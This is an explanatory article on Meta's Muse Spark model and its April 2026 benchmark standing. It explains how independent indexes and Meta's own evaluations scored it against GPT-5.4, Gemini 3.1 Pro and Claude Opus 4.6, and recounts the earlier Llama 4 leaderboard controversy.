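# Muse Spark's benchmark results and its standing against rival AI models in April 2026

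## What was Muse Spark, and what was expected of it?

Muse Spark is a large language model that Meta released on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit Meta had set up the previous summer to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. That score placed it fourth, behind one model from each of those three companies.

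Meta announced the model in two posts. The one for the general public, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), called it "small and fast by design" and said that larger models were on the way. Neither post gives a parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, so readers could not check how small it was. The technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described a "natively multimodal reasoning model", meaning one that takes in images as well as text and works through a problem step by step before it answers. It was the first reasoning model Meta had released, as Kahn (2026) noted in the Fortune article *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

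Muse Spark was free to use in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, with a quick Instant mode and a slower Thinking mode. Meta promised to add a Contemplating mode later, in which several agents reason in parallel. The model was due to reach WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the company's smart glasses within weeks. Meta opened the programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, only to selected partners in a private preview, and VentureBeat found no price list. Meta also kept the weights closed, whereas anyone could download, run and modify its earlier Llama models. Kahn judged this more restrictive than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

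### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

Meta had released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, almost exactly a year earlier, on 5 April 2025. That release explains both why Meta started again and why many people distrusted the company's reported scores. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

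Meta also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. That score placed Maverick second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of contests.

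Nobody could download the model that earned this score. Meta's announcement credits the score to "an experimental chat version". *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reported that other Meta material described that version as "optimized for conversationality". Within days, LMArena's operators objected that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They tightened their rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental model's answers in these were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth.

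The version of Maverick that Meta released ranked 32nd once LMArena added it. The thirty-place drop exaggerates the difference in quality, since the gaps between models on that list are often marginal, as The Decoder pointed out. But developers who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one tested. Willison, an independent researcher, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him for that reason.

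Meta acknowledged this but did not admit fault. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and LMArena's rules at the time did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions, which would have let the models reproduce answers they had already seen. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, called this "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to early problems at the services hosting the models.

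Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena in a single month before the launch. The site allowed a few large developers to do this and publish only the score they liked best. Any score based on votes contains some random error, so the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the top score would still have been, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on the site. They disclosed this and supported their argument with simulations and their own test entries.

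Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the bluntest account. As he left the company, he told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This goes well beyond Meta's statements of April 2025, which concern one special version on one leaderboard. When Muse Spark launched, Kahn wrote that Meta had "later admitted" to using specialized versions for several kinds of task, which is also closer to LeCun's account than to Meta's statements. LeCun was senior enough to know, but he said he had done almost nothing with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after open disagreement with the people now in charge of them.

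### The new lab

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" about Llama 4, LeCun said, and sidelined the whole organization that had built it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer. At the end of that month Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The unit combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab for the next generation of models, all under Wang. To staff it, Meta offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

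Over the nine months before the launch, the new team rebuilt the model's architecture, training methods and data selection. Meta said it could now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computation to performance, and used it to estimate how much computation the new recipe would need to reach a given level. The figure describes training efficiency and doesn't show how Muse Spark compares with other companies' models. Outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement.

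### What Meta and the press led people to expect

Zuckerberg wrote in his founding memo that Meta would begin research on new models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so", according to the text Windows Central printed. The frontier is the most capable models available at the time. Taken literally, his timeline meant reaching it around the middle of 2026.

By January 2026 Meta's executives were speaking more cautiously. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said at Davos that the lab had delivered its first important models internally and that they were "very good" (Dastin, 2026, *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*). He added that a "tremendous amount of work" remained after the initial training. A week later, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that he expected the first models to "be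 good" but to matter more as evidence of a "rapid trajectory". When a JPMorgan analyst asked about the path to a frontier model that year, Zuckerberg declined to give details and said that Meta had not built the lab to ship one model.

He did say that Meta would "steadily push the frontier" as it released more models during 2026, and the company's planned spending made modest expectations hard to believe. On the same call, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that the midpoint is almost twice the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. Meta's finance chief named the new lab as one reason for the increase.

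The press knew Meta's coming text model by its codename, Avocado, and had expected it in the first quarter. On 12 March the New York Times reported, based on a leak, that Meta had delayed it until May at the earliest. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model had trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. It did better than Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0, and Meta's leadership had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google. A separate source cited in Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) also placed the model between the two Gemini versions.

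Muse Spark was released less than four weeks later, before the earliest date in those reports. People who remembered the memo and the spending could fairly ask why it wasn't leading. Those who had read the March reports expected a model that lost to Gemini 3, so fourth place was a pleasant surprise. Much of the later disagreement over the model comes from judging the same score against these different expectations.

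### The rival models, and how to read a score

In April 2026, Muse Spark was compared mainly with four models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Google had followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month. Elon Musk's company xAI had also released a test version of Grok 4.20, which some tables list as Grok 4.2, in February. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March. Meta was therefore comparing Muse Spark with models that were about two months old at most.

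To score a model on a benchmark, a tester gives it each task and marks its answer. The tester compares multiple-choice answers with an answer key, and uses software to run the model's code and check whether it works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, and it depends on several choices that have nothing to do with which model is better.

Most frontier models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. A higher setting tends to produce better results on hard problems, but it takes longer and costs more. Companies tend to publish scores from the top setting, so users who leave the model on its default, or who pick Instant mode in Meta's app, may get weaker answers than the published scores suggest.

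Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and collects its answer. The scaffold matters most for tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. With a good scaffold, the model can search the files, run the program, read the error message and try again, instead of only writing out a proposed fix. Two testers using different scaffolds can therefore get quite different scores from the same model.

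A developer that tests its own model makes all these choices itself and also decides which benchmarks to publish. Even an honest developer can produce flattering results, because its engineers know which settings suit their model. An independent tester tries to put every model through the same procedure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Meta reported 42.8% for Muse Spark without tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%. On MMMU Pro, which tests image understanding, the results were 80.4% and 80.5%, respectively. VentureBeat published both comparisons. The Llama 4 affair was worse than a difference in settings, because the model tested was not the one released.

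Independent scores also have weaknesses. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis changed its marking to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". This raised Llama 4 Scout's Intelligence Index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, though neither model had changed, The Decoder reported. The firm also sometimes replaces the tests in its index. Maverick scores 18 on version 4.0, which was in use when Muse Spark came out. VentureBeat wrote that Maverick "debuted in 2025" with that score, but it debuted with 49 on an older and easier set of tests. Muse Spark's 52 can be compared with the 18, but comparing it with the 49 would make a year's improvement look like only three points.

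## What did the score of 52 measure, and did other independent tests agree?

Artificial Analysis got the score of 52 by running Muse Spark through ten benchmarks, putting each result on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaging them using fixed weights. The score doesn't mean that Muse Spark answered 52% of questions correctly, or that it is twice as capable as a model that scored 26.

The score also depends heavily on which tests go into the average. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the best score dropped from 73 to about 50. The score fell because the firm had removed three tests that the leading models had nearly mastered and added three much harder ones. One of the removed tests was a set of competition mathematics problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored almost 97%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps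 Intelligence Index*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. A test like that can no longer separate good models from better ones, and some of its questions may have been in the models' training data.

Muse Spark's own score later dropped for the same reason. By August 2026 Artificial Analysis had changed the tests again, and its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed the April model at 43.

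### The ten benchmarks

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 from January to June 2026. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. The table shows the tests in each category and Muse Spark's scores, which come from Artificial Analysis' launch-day post, *Muse Spark* (2026), and Design for Online's *Muse Spark* (2026), a profile that republishes Artificial Analysis' figures. Neither source gives a result for AA-Omniscience.

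| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (25%) | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for real occupations | Elo 1427 |
| | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer fix a phone problem | 91.5% |
| Coding (25%) | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs at a command line | 45.5% |
| | SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 51.5% |
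| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | – |
| | AA-LCR | Answer questions about very long documents | 69.7% |
| | IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 75.9% |
| Scientific Reasoning (25%) | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 39.9% |
| | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.4% |
| | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 11% |

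The Agents category consists of agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a second AI model plays a customer with a phone problem, such as a lost data connection. The tested model can make some repairs itself, but it has to explain to the customer how to make those that only the customer can make. It passes if the simulated phone works at the end, regardless of how the conversation went. GDPval-AA covers work from 44 occupations and has no answer key. A model judge, which is an AI model used to grade other models, compares two models' files for the same assignment, and the firm converts the verdicts into Elo scores.

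Terminal-Bench Hard has 44 tasks that a model must do by typing commands, such as recovering a password, modernizing a COBOL program or installing Windows XP. The model gets up to 100 rounds of giving commands and reading the results, and it passes a task only if the finished work satisfies every automatic check. SciCode breaks scientific research problems into steps, and the model must write code for each step using the scientific background supplied.

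In the General category, AA-LCR has 100 questions, each with about 100,000 tokens of reports, legal texts or survey results, roughly the length of a novel. The model has to reason across several documents to answer. IFBench has 294 requests with precise rules about counting, formatting and rearranging sentences. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

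The three science tests vary widely in difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all of which two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns about 25%. The firm used the 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that don't involve images. More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's 70 problems, which VentureBeat compares to the warm-up exercises a professor might give a new graduate student. Muse Spark's score of 11% amounts to about eight problems.

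The firm uses a model to grade four of the ten tests. In GDPval-AA, the judge decides which model's work is better. In the other three, AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, it mainly checks whether an answer means the same as the correct one, which leaves less room for subjective judgment.

### How ten scores become one

The coding category shows how the averaging works. If Terminal-Bench Hard counts for two thirds of the category and SciCode for one third, Muse Spark's score is:

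(2/3 × 45.5) + (1/3 × 51.5) = 30.3 + 17.2 = 47.5

Design for Online lists the model's coding score as exactly 47.5. The weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1 have the same two-to-one ratio, with 16% for the command-line test and 8% for SciCode.

The science category score is 46.4 if its three tests count equally, or 44.8 if Humanity's Last Exam counts for half, as it did in version 4.1. The overall score before rounding was 52.2, so the four category scores add up to 208.8. Subtracting 47.5 for coding and about 45 for science leaves an average of about 58 for the other two categories. The calculation can't go further because AA-Omniscience alone makes up an eighth of the index.

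Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark did well on reasoning but that its agentic performance "does not stand out." The raw scores alone suggest that science was a weakness and agentic work a strength, but a raw score mostly shows how hard the test is. Judging a model's strengths and weaknesses requires comparing it with other models on the same test. Muse Spark's 91.5% on τ²-Bench is the highest number in the table, but several other models had also scored that high. Its 11% on CritPt is the lowest, yet it was the fifth-best result the firm had recorded, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3%.

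The way a test enters the average can also change the order of the models, as happened with AA-Omniscience. The firm reports two figures for this test: accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gets right, and a hallucination rate, which appears to be the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The DeepLearning.AI article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but that can't be correct, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which together exceed 100%. If the rate covers only the 46% of questions that Gemini 3 Pro failed to get right, the model gave wrong answers on about 40.5% of the whole test. The benchmark's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which gives 13.5, in line with the 13 that Gemini received. For Claude Opus 4.5,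 with 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate, the same calculation gives 10, which matches its published score.

Gemini 3 Pro therefore beat Claude Opus 4.5 on this benchmark by 13 to 10. But VentureBeat reported that the Intelligence Index uses the two figures separately and gives each a weight of 6.25%. If it counts the hallucination rate in reverse, as the current version does, Gemini gets 54 and 12, an average of 33, while Claude gets 43 and 42, an average of 42.5. That would put Claude ahead and add 1.2 points to its lead on the whole index. When version 4.0 came out, Claude Opus 4.5 was second with 49 points and Gemini 3 Pro was third with 48.

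### Fourth place and the margin of error

On the day of Muse Spark's release, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 led the index with 57 points each. Claude Opus 4.6 had 53 and Muse Spark 52, according to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article. The rivals' scores come from high or maximum reasoning settings.

In one post, Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark was behind only those three models, which makes it fourth, and that it was among the top five. It probably wrote "top five" because of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February and that scored 53.6 in a June list, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Spark was fifth if that model is counted, and fourth if only the best model from each company is counted.

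The firm estimates a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its scores, based on running some models more than ten times. On an index that goes up to 100, this presumably means one point in either direction. If two scores can each be off by a point, the difference between them can be off by about 1.4 points (the square root of 1² + 1²). Muse Spark trails Claude Opus 4.6 by about one point, which is too small a gap to show which is better. The order of the top two is even less certain, since MEO Advisors lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8. Muse Spark trails both by about five points, which is well outside the margin.

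That margin covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same tests. It doesn't cover the choice of questions, and some of the tests are short. Terminal-Bench Hard, for example, has 44 tasks, so each is worth 2.3 points on that benchmark. The benchmark makes up a sixth of the index, so solving one more task in all three attempts raises a model's total by almost 0.4 points. Three more such tasks would have brought Muse Spark level with Claude Opus 4.6.

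The margin also doesn't cover mistakes in the marking. The firm later corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys in AA-LCR. It also raised SciCode's time limit from 60 to 300 seconds, because the old limit had failed programs that were correct but slow. The physicists behind CritPt revised their problems to remove errors and typos. These flaws affected every model, though not necessarily to the same degree. If AA-LCR counted for a sixteenth of the index, the wrong keys could have moved a model's total by up to one point. The flaws make the one-point gap even less meaningful, but they seem unlikely to account for a gap of five points.

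Muse Spark was five points behind the top score, but it would have matched or narrowly beaten the model that led the index in January. That model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025 and which scored 51. By the time Meta released Muse Spark, four months after GPT-5.2, Google and OpenAI had raised the top score by six points.

### Similar totals, different strengths

About half of Muse Spark's deficit came from coding. *Life After Llama* gives coding scores of 57 for GPT-5.4, 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47 for Muse Spark. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, so the coding gap of nearly ten points between Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 accounts for about 2.4 points of their 4.6-point overall gap. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding accounts for 2.1 points out of 5. In the other three categories, Muse Spark trailed these two models by only about three to four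 points on average.

A model with a higher total score can still be worse at particular tasks. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, just below Muse Spark overall, but Sonnet scored four points higher on coding and was well ahead on the office work in GDPval-AA. Muse Spark solved more than three times as many of the physics problems.

The index also leaves out one of Muse Spark's best results. VentureBeat described version 4.0 as a text-only test in English, and Artificial Analysis tests image understanding separately. Muse Spark's 80.5% on MMMU Pro, the image test mentioned earlier, was the second-best score Artificial Analysis had measured, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.4%. Image understanding matters more than command-line programming for a model that Meta meant to put into smart glasses. Muse Spark would also have benefited if the index gave credit for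 reaching a score with less computation.

### Testing before release

Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to Muse Spark so the firm could run its own tests. The results were ready on launch day, but few people could repeat them because there was no public API. A proper test requires sending a model thousands of questions under controlled settings, which people couldn't do in Meta's app.

The firm's post doesn't describe any check that the model it reached through Meta's private connection was the same as the one in the app. There is no evidence that the two differed, but the question matters more with Meta than it would with most models because of the Llama 4 affair.

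Meta reported a score of 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to Fortune, and Artificial Analysis measured 88.4%, a difference of about two questions out of 198. Both scores are below those of Muse Spark's three main rivals, which Fortune puts between 92.7% and 94.3%. Meta doesn't seem to have inflated its score through its choice of settings, but the agreement can't show whether the public got the same model that was tested.

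Independent testing also offers little protection against a model that has already seen the questions. Most of the ten benchmarks are freely available, and any developer's training data may include them, accidentally or deliberately. CritPt is safer than most because its problems were new and its creators mark the answers on their own server, which only approved laboratories and researchers can use. Muse Spark scored 11% on CritPt, close to the 11.5% that had put GPT-5.2 in the lead in January. Muse Spark's overall score also placed it near GPT-5.2, so its result on the test that is hardest to memorize doesn't suggest that the overall score was too high.

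### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines benchmarks in a different way. Artificial Analysis puts every model through the same ten tests. Epoch collects whatever results exist, as long as there are at least four for a model, and estimates from them how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

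expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α describes how steeply scores on it rise as models improve. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's estimated capability most. Epoch's software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, so nobody sets the difficulty by hand.

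The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI says it fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. We can therefore say that one model is four points ahead of another, but it isn't meaningful to call it 3% better.

Results on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, can help show what those points mean. GPT-5 nano, a small model with an ECI of 139 at the time, solved 8% of the problems in the main set, and GPT-5 solved 25% with its medium reasoning setting. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, Muse Spark has an ECI of 152.6 and GPT-5.4 has one of 156.5. A curve of the above form through the two FrontierMath results predicts scores of about 31% and 42% for models with those ECIs. These percentages are only a rough illustration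 of the gap between the two models, not test results.

| Model | Intelligence Index 4.0 | ECI | 90% interval for the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 152.6 | 150.7 to 156.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | 133.0 | 128.5 to 135.0 |

The same three models are ahead of Muse Spark on both measures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from a tie for first place to third. Meta again ranks fourth among the companies, but barely, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 152.2 and xAI's Grok 4.20 has 152.1. Eight individual models released before Muse Spark have a higher ECI, including five from OpenAI.

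These estimates are much less precise than the ranking suggests. Muse Spark's interval runs from below Grok 4.20 to just above the central estimate for GPT-5.4. It is also wider than those of the other models released that spring with similar scores, perhaps because Epoch had fewer results for Muse Spark. Epoch's data are consistent with fourth place, but also with second or seventh.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning* reported an ECI of 154 for Muse Spark, dated 17 April, which placed it above GPT-5.2. In the September table, Muse Spark is just below GPT-5.2, at 152.6 to 153.3. Both rankings can be right, because Epoch recalculates all the values together whenever it adds new models or results, so a model's ECI can change without the model being retested. The same article called the score a 12% improvement on earlier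 frontier models, but percentages aren't meaningful on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Taken literally, the claim would give those earlier models an ECI of about 137.5, the level of GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The ECI is a weaker check on Meta than the Intelligence Index, for which Artificial Analysis ran every test itself. Epoch runs some of the ECI's tests and takes other results from public leaderboards, but it also uses scores that developers report for their own models, and it acknowledges that they might pick flattering ones. Muse Spark had no public API, so outsiders had few ways to test it in its first weeks. Meta's own figures may therefore have counted for more in the model's ECI score than developers' figures usually do. Epoch's table doesn't show how much of the score came from each source.

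Neither index measures how much people like a model's answers, which is how Llama 4 came second on LMArena. Epoch excludes Elo scores because its formula needs results between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes Elo scores from GDPval-AA, but a model judges the answers there.

Still, the two indexes agree well on how far behind Muse Spark was. Both put it about level with GPT-5.2, a four-month-old model. Epoch has fitted a trend line to the models that set a record on release, which shows a gain of about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The line reached Muse Spark's level in early October 2025, six months before its release. The actual leader in April was GPT-5.4 Pro, with an ECI of 158.6, which put Muse Spark six points, or about five months, behind. But Meta counted OpenAI's Pro models among the "extreme reasoning modes", to be compared with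 Muse Spark's Contemplating mode. The ordinary GPT-5.4 was less than four points ahead, or a little over three months.

Meta roughly halved its gap to the best model on the ECI in a year. When Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, it was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time. A year later, Muse Spark was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. The remaining gap suggests that Artificial Analysis was too generous when it wrote on launch day that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier.

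Much of that progress may have come simply from building a reasoning model, which Gemini 2.5 Pro already was and Maverick was not. Maverick was only 4.6 points behind the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5. Muse Spark is 3.9 points behind GPT-5.4, and Epoch's intervals are too wide to distinguish that gap from Maverick's.

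## How did Meta test the model, and where did it lead?

Although Muse Spark was only fourth on the Intelligence Index, Meta's own results put it first on several individual tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* covers 19 benchmarks, counting the two versions of the medical test MedXpertQA separately. Seven test image understanding, and two more test medical knowledge or advice in text. Meta had put particular effort into both areas, so its choice of tests probably made Muse Spark look better than a random selection would have. But Meta also published unfavourable results, including several coding scores and a poor score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

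### How Meta compared the models

Meta compared Muse Spark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. On most tests it had two scores for each rival, one published by the developer and one from Meta's own run through the developer's API, and it used the higher one. This favours the rivals, because the higher of two equally reliable scores is on average about 0.56 standard errors above the true level. Meta had benefited from a larger version of the same effect when it picked among its Llama 4 variants on LMArena. Using the higher score also protects rivals if Meta's engineers set up a test badly.

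Meta ran every model at its highest reasoning effort ("max" for Claude, "xhigh" for GPT-5.4 and "high" for Gemini), a choice that was fair to the rivals. At these settings, Claude and GPT-5.4 produced more than twice as much text as Muse Spark in Artificial Analysis' tests.

For coding and agentic tests, Meta instead used the developer's published score when one existed and ran the test itself only when none did. Using published scores should also help the rivals, because those scores normally come from a scaffold that suits the developer's own model. Muse Spark could gain an advantage when Meta ran the test, because the rivals then worked in the scaffold Meta used for its own models. Meta acknowledged that this scaffold's tools and instructions might not suit the rivals and that their scores might not reflect their best performance.

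Meta took care over details of the setup that could have unfairly lowered its rivals' scores. ScreenSpot Pro, for example, shows a model a screenshot and asks it to point to a particular button or menu. An answer is correct if the point lies inside the right box. Gemini gives the vertical coordinate first, so a tester who expected the horizontal one first would mark good answers wrong. Meta allowed for this. It left out Grok's result because it suspected that Grok used a different coordinate system from the one the test asked for, which might have made its score unfairly low. It also gave Muse Spark and Gemini a tool for cropping images, and GPT-5.4 a programming tool, trying to use the setup that helped each model most.

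In seven of the tests, Meta used an AI model to read or judge the answers, and each time it was an OpenAI model. If these models give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, the bias would help GPT-5.4, not Muse Spark. This matters mainly for HealthBench Hard, which tests health advice, because in most of the others the model only picks out a final answer or compares it with a known correct one.

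Two more results, for the customer service test τ²-Bench Telecom and the office work test GDPval-AA, came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboards, and Meta had no part in scoring them. Because Meta's figures came from these leaderboards, the leaderboards can't serve as a second check on them. VentureBeat noticed that Meta listed an Elo score of 1444 for GDPval-AA, while Artificial Analysis gave 1427. Elo scores change as new comparisons come in, so the two figures may date from different days.

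For most of the rivals' scores, Meta's methodology doesn't show whether the number came from the developer or from Meta. It also doesn't show how many versions of Muse Spark or wordings of the instructions Meta tried before settling on the published ones. Outsiders can't check whether Muse Spark had seen the questions in training, but Meta took precautions during the tests. It cut off internet access while models ran code on images, and when models could browse the web on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked four sites where they might have found the questions.

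### Images and charts

The table shows Meta's figures in percent, as VentureBeat, Kahn and *Life After Llama* reported them. A dash means that none of them reported the score.

| Benchmark | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 65.3 | – |
| MMMU-Pro (academic questions with images) | 80.4 | – | 83.9 | – | – |
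| SimpleVQA (facts about pictures) | 71.3 | 61.1 | 72.4 | – | 57.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 42.8 | 40.1 | 20.6 | 14.8 | – |
| MedXpertQA (medical questions with images) | 78.4 | – | 81.3 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 74.8 | – | – | 73.7 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 88.5 |

Muse Spark's best vision result was on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model might have to find where two curves cross or which of several methods improves fastest. Meta used 1,000 questions, so a score of about 85% has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 1.6. Muse Spark's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-5.4 is a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. Its leads of 6 points over Gemini and 21 over Claude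 are too large to be luck, though a poor setup could explain part of Claude's low score if that score came from Meta's own run.

Gemini matched or beat Muse Spark on the other image tests. It led by 3.5 points on MMMU-Pro, where each question has ten possible answers. SimpleVQA has 2,024 questions in English and Chinese that require a model to recognize what is in a picture and recall a fact about it. Gemini led by 1.1 points there, less than the standard error of the difference, so the two models were effectively equal. Both scored more than ten points above GPT-5.4, a clear gap on a test of this size.

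ZeroBench, a set of 100 very difficult visual puzzles, needs more care. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists Muse Spark at 33%, but Meta followed the benchmark's leaderboard in reporting pass@5, the share of puzzles that a model solves in at least one of five attempts. The chance of solving a puzzle on a single attempt could be much lower. If Muse Spark had the same chance p on every puzzle, then:

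1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.33, which gives p ≈ 0.08

At the other extreme, the model could have solved the same 33 puzzles every time and no others, and its single-attempt score would also be 33%. Its chance of solving one of these puzzles in a single attempt is therefore between 8% and 33%. LLM Stats gives 11% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but that figure may not be based on five attempts.

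VentureBeat called Muse Spark "particularly dominant" in multimodal reasoning. The chart results fit that description, but Gemini scored higher on MMMU-Pro, SimpleVQA and the medical image questions. The scores support the more modest claim in Meta's launch post, which described "strong performance" on visual science questions and on recognizing and locating things in an image.

### Web research and science

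In DeepSearchQA, a model uses a search engine and a simple browser to answer questions whose answer is a list. Its score takes account of both missing and wrong items. Suppose the correct list has ten items and the model returns eight, of which six are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 67%

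Muse Spark scored 74.8% on DeepSearchQA, 1.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in Meta's comparison, but a lead that small means little. Meta wrote that it chose one search engine for all the models, which implies that it ran the rivals itself, in a setup not designed for them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on the model's successor, reports that corrections to the grading and the test system slightly changed the DeepSearchQA results for Meta's own model and Gemini. Similar corrections could easily have reversed the order in April.

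Muse Spark's lead also depended on Meta's choice of rivals, all four of which were closed models from American companies. LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.5, which came out about two months before Muse Spark, at 77.1% on DeepSearchQA, 2.3 points higher than Muse Spark. That makes it hard to call Muse Spark the leader, though it doesn't prove that Kimi was better at research, because the two companies may have used different search tools. Kimi K2.5 was behind on the nine other benchmarks that LLM Stats compares, in one case against Muse Spark's Contemplating mode. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, two open models released around the same time as Muse Spark, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.5's successor, K2.6, beat it on most benchmarks.

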